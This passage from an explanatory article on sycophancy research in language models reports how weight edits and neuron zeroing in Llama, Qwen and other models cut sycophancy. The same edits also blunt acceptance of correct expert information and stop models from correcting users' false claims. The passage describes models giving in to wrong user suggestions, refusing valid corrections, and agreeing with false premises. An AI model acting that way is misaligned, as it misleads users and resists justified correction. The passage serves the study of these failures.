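Other ways of reducing sycophancy did worse on MMLU. A system prompt that asked Llama not to be overly agreeable cut the rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, much further than the edit did, but it also cut the MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9%. Steering lowered the MMLU score to 45.0% and reduced the rate of giving in only to 55.0%. By these benchmarks, the weight edit would be the obvious choice for anyone worried about side effects.

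### What they missed

The side effect appeared when Shapira and colleagues attributed claims to reliable sources, such as a subject expert, a textbook or the result of a lookup tool. They measured how far each claim moved the model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. Larger numbers mean that the claim had more influence:

| Claim in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
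|---|---|---|
| Reliable source gives the right answer, model was wrong | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |
| Reliable source doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 (−15%) | 17.20 → 11.29 (−34%) |
| User gives a wrong answer, model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
| User doubts the model's right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 (−11%) | 14.05 → 8.53 (−39%) |

Suppose the original Llama gives the right answer a probability of only 1%, or log-odds of −4.6. If a reliable source then states that answer, an average shift of 6.14 in the log-odds raises the probability to 82%, and the model corrects itself. After the edit, a shift of 2.86 raises it only to 15%, so the model will usually stay wrong.

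In Llama, the edit reduced the influence of justified corrections from the user by 53% and that of false suggestions by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where correct statements lost 25% of their influence and false ones lost 42%. An average shift of 18.72 is still enough to change almost any answer, but Qwen also changed its answers less often in nearly every condition, presumably because the shift was much smaller on many questions.

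To test whether the edit had simply made the models worse at learning from their prompts, the researchers replaced the labels in two classification tasks with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models could learn what the labels meant only from examples in the prompt. Llama's score fell from 90% to 88% on one task and rose from 42% to 43% on the other. Qwen's scores rose by 6 and 4 points. Each task had only 100 questions, which is enough to rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

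The selected weights provide further evidence of a shared mechanism. Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources as the target set. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. This overlap was partial, since two sycophancy selections from different samples shared 85% and 70% of their weights. But weights selected for recalling facts in TriviaQA shared only about 1% with the sycophancy set, so the overlap is unlikely to come from answering factual questions in general.

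Adding justified corrections to the preservation set might protect some of the shared weights, but it would probably also weaken the edit, since those weights support both behaviours. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the two behaviours will take further training.

Much larger models show the same connection without any edit. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from credible sources less often (27% against 98%), even when they were right. A low sycophancy score may therefore reflect stubbornness as much as good judgement.

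An editor could easily build the missing test by collecting questions that the model gets wrong, adding a correct statement from a reliable source to each, and counting how often the model switches to the right answer. Reporting this rate beside the rate at which the model accepts false claims would show whether an edit made it better at telling true claims from false ones or just less likely to change its answers.

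### Correcting the user and giving in to the user

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found another useful behaviour that depends on the same neurons as sycophancy. Their method runs each prompt through the model twice, once with a true premise and once with a false one, and scores neuron n as

I_n = c_n × Δa_n.

Here Δa_n is the change in the neuron's activation, and c_n is the effect of its output vector on the score of "No" relative to "Yes". A neuron that responds strongly to the false premise but does not affect the choice between the two words gets a score of zero. The sign of c_n also shows which word the neuron makes more likely, which CETT and BiasScore do not show.

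Liu and colleagues zeroed 20 of the neurons the method had selected in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. They asked the model 30 factual questions that it answered correctly, then asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The original model gave in on 11 of the 30 questions (36.7%), and the edited model gave in on none. With so few questions, the edited model's true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

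With ten neurons zeroed, the edited model stood by its own answers when challenged, but a different test showed that it no longer corrected users who began with a false claim. On 200 such prompts, the original model corrected the user 51.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the edited model.

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to a single function, which they call second-guessing. These neurons help the model question statements already in the conversation, so zeroing them stops the model from correcting the user's false claims and also from apologising for its own correct answers and replacing them with wrong ones.

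The edit seems to have left the underlying facts intact. When a user claimed that London was the capital of France, the edited model first agreed, then correctly gave London as the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris as the capital of France. The fall to 0% may overstate the damage if the scoring depended mainly on how an answer began. Even so, the wrong opening could mislead a user who stops reading after "Yes, that is correct".

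The loss also came in sudden steps. On the 16 prompts used to study the neurons one by one, the original model made 14 corrections. Zeroing the top neuron left 13, zeroing the top two left nine, and zeroing the top five left four. Zeroing only the first neuron changed one answer and zeroing only the second changed two, but zeroing both changed five, so testing each neuron on its own would have underestimated the side effect.

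Turning the same neurons up increased corrections. When Liu and colleagues doubled the activations of ten neurons, the correction rate on the 200 prompts rose from 51.5% to 88%, and in the larger Qwen3-4B it rose from 49% to 63%. Multiplying the activations by five made the output less coherent. If second-guessing is the right explanation, doubling should also make a model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer, so anyone who uses this edit to improve corrections needs to test for that too.

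MMLU cannot detect any of these changes, because its questions contain no false claim to correct and no second message from the user. A sycophancy test can also miss them if it uses only one kind of conversation. Shapira and colleagues' edit made models resist false claims both in the user's first message and after the model had answered. The 20-neuron edit scored perfectly when the false claim came after the model's answer, but zeroing just 10 neurons made the model fail when the claim was in the first message.
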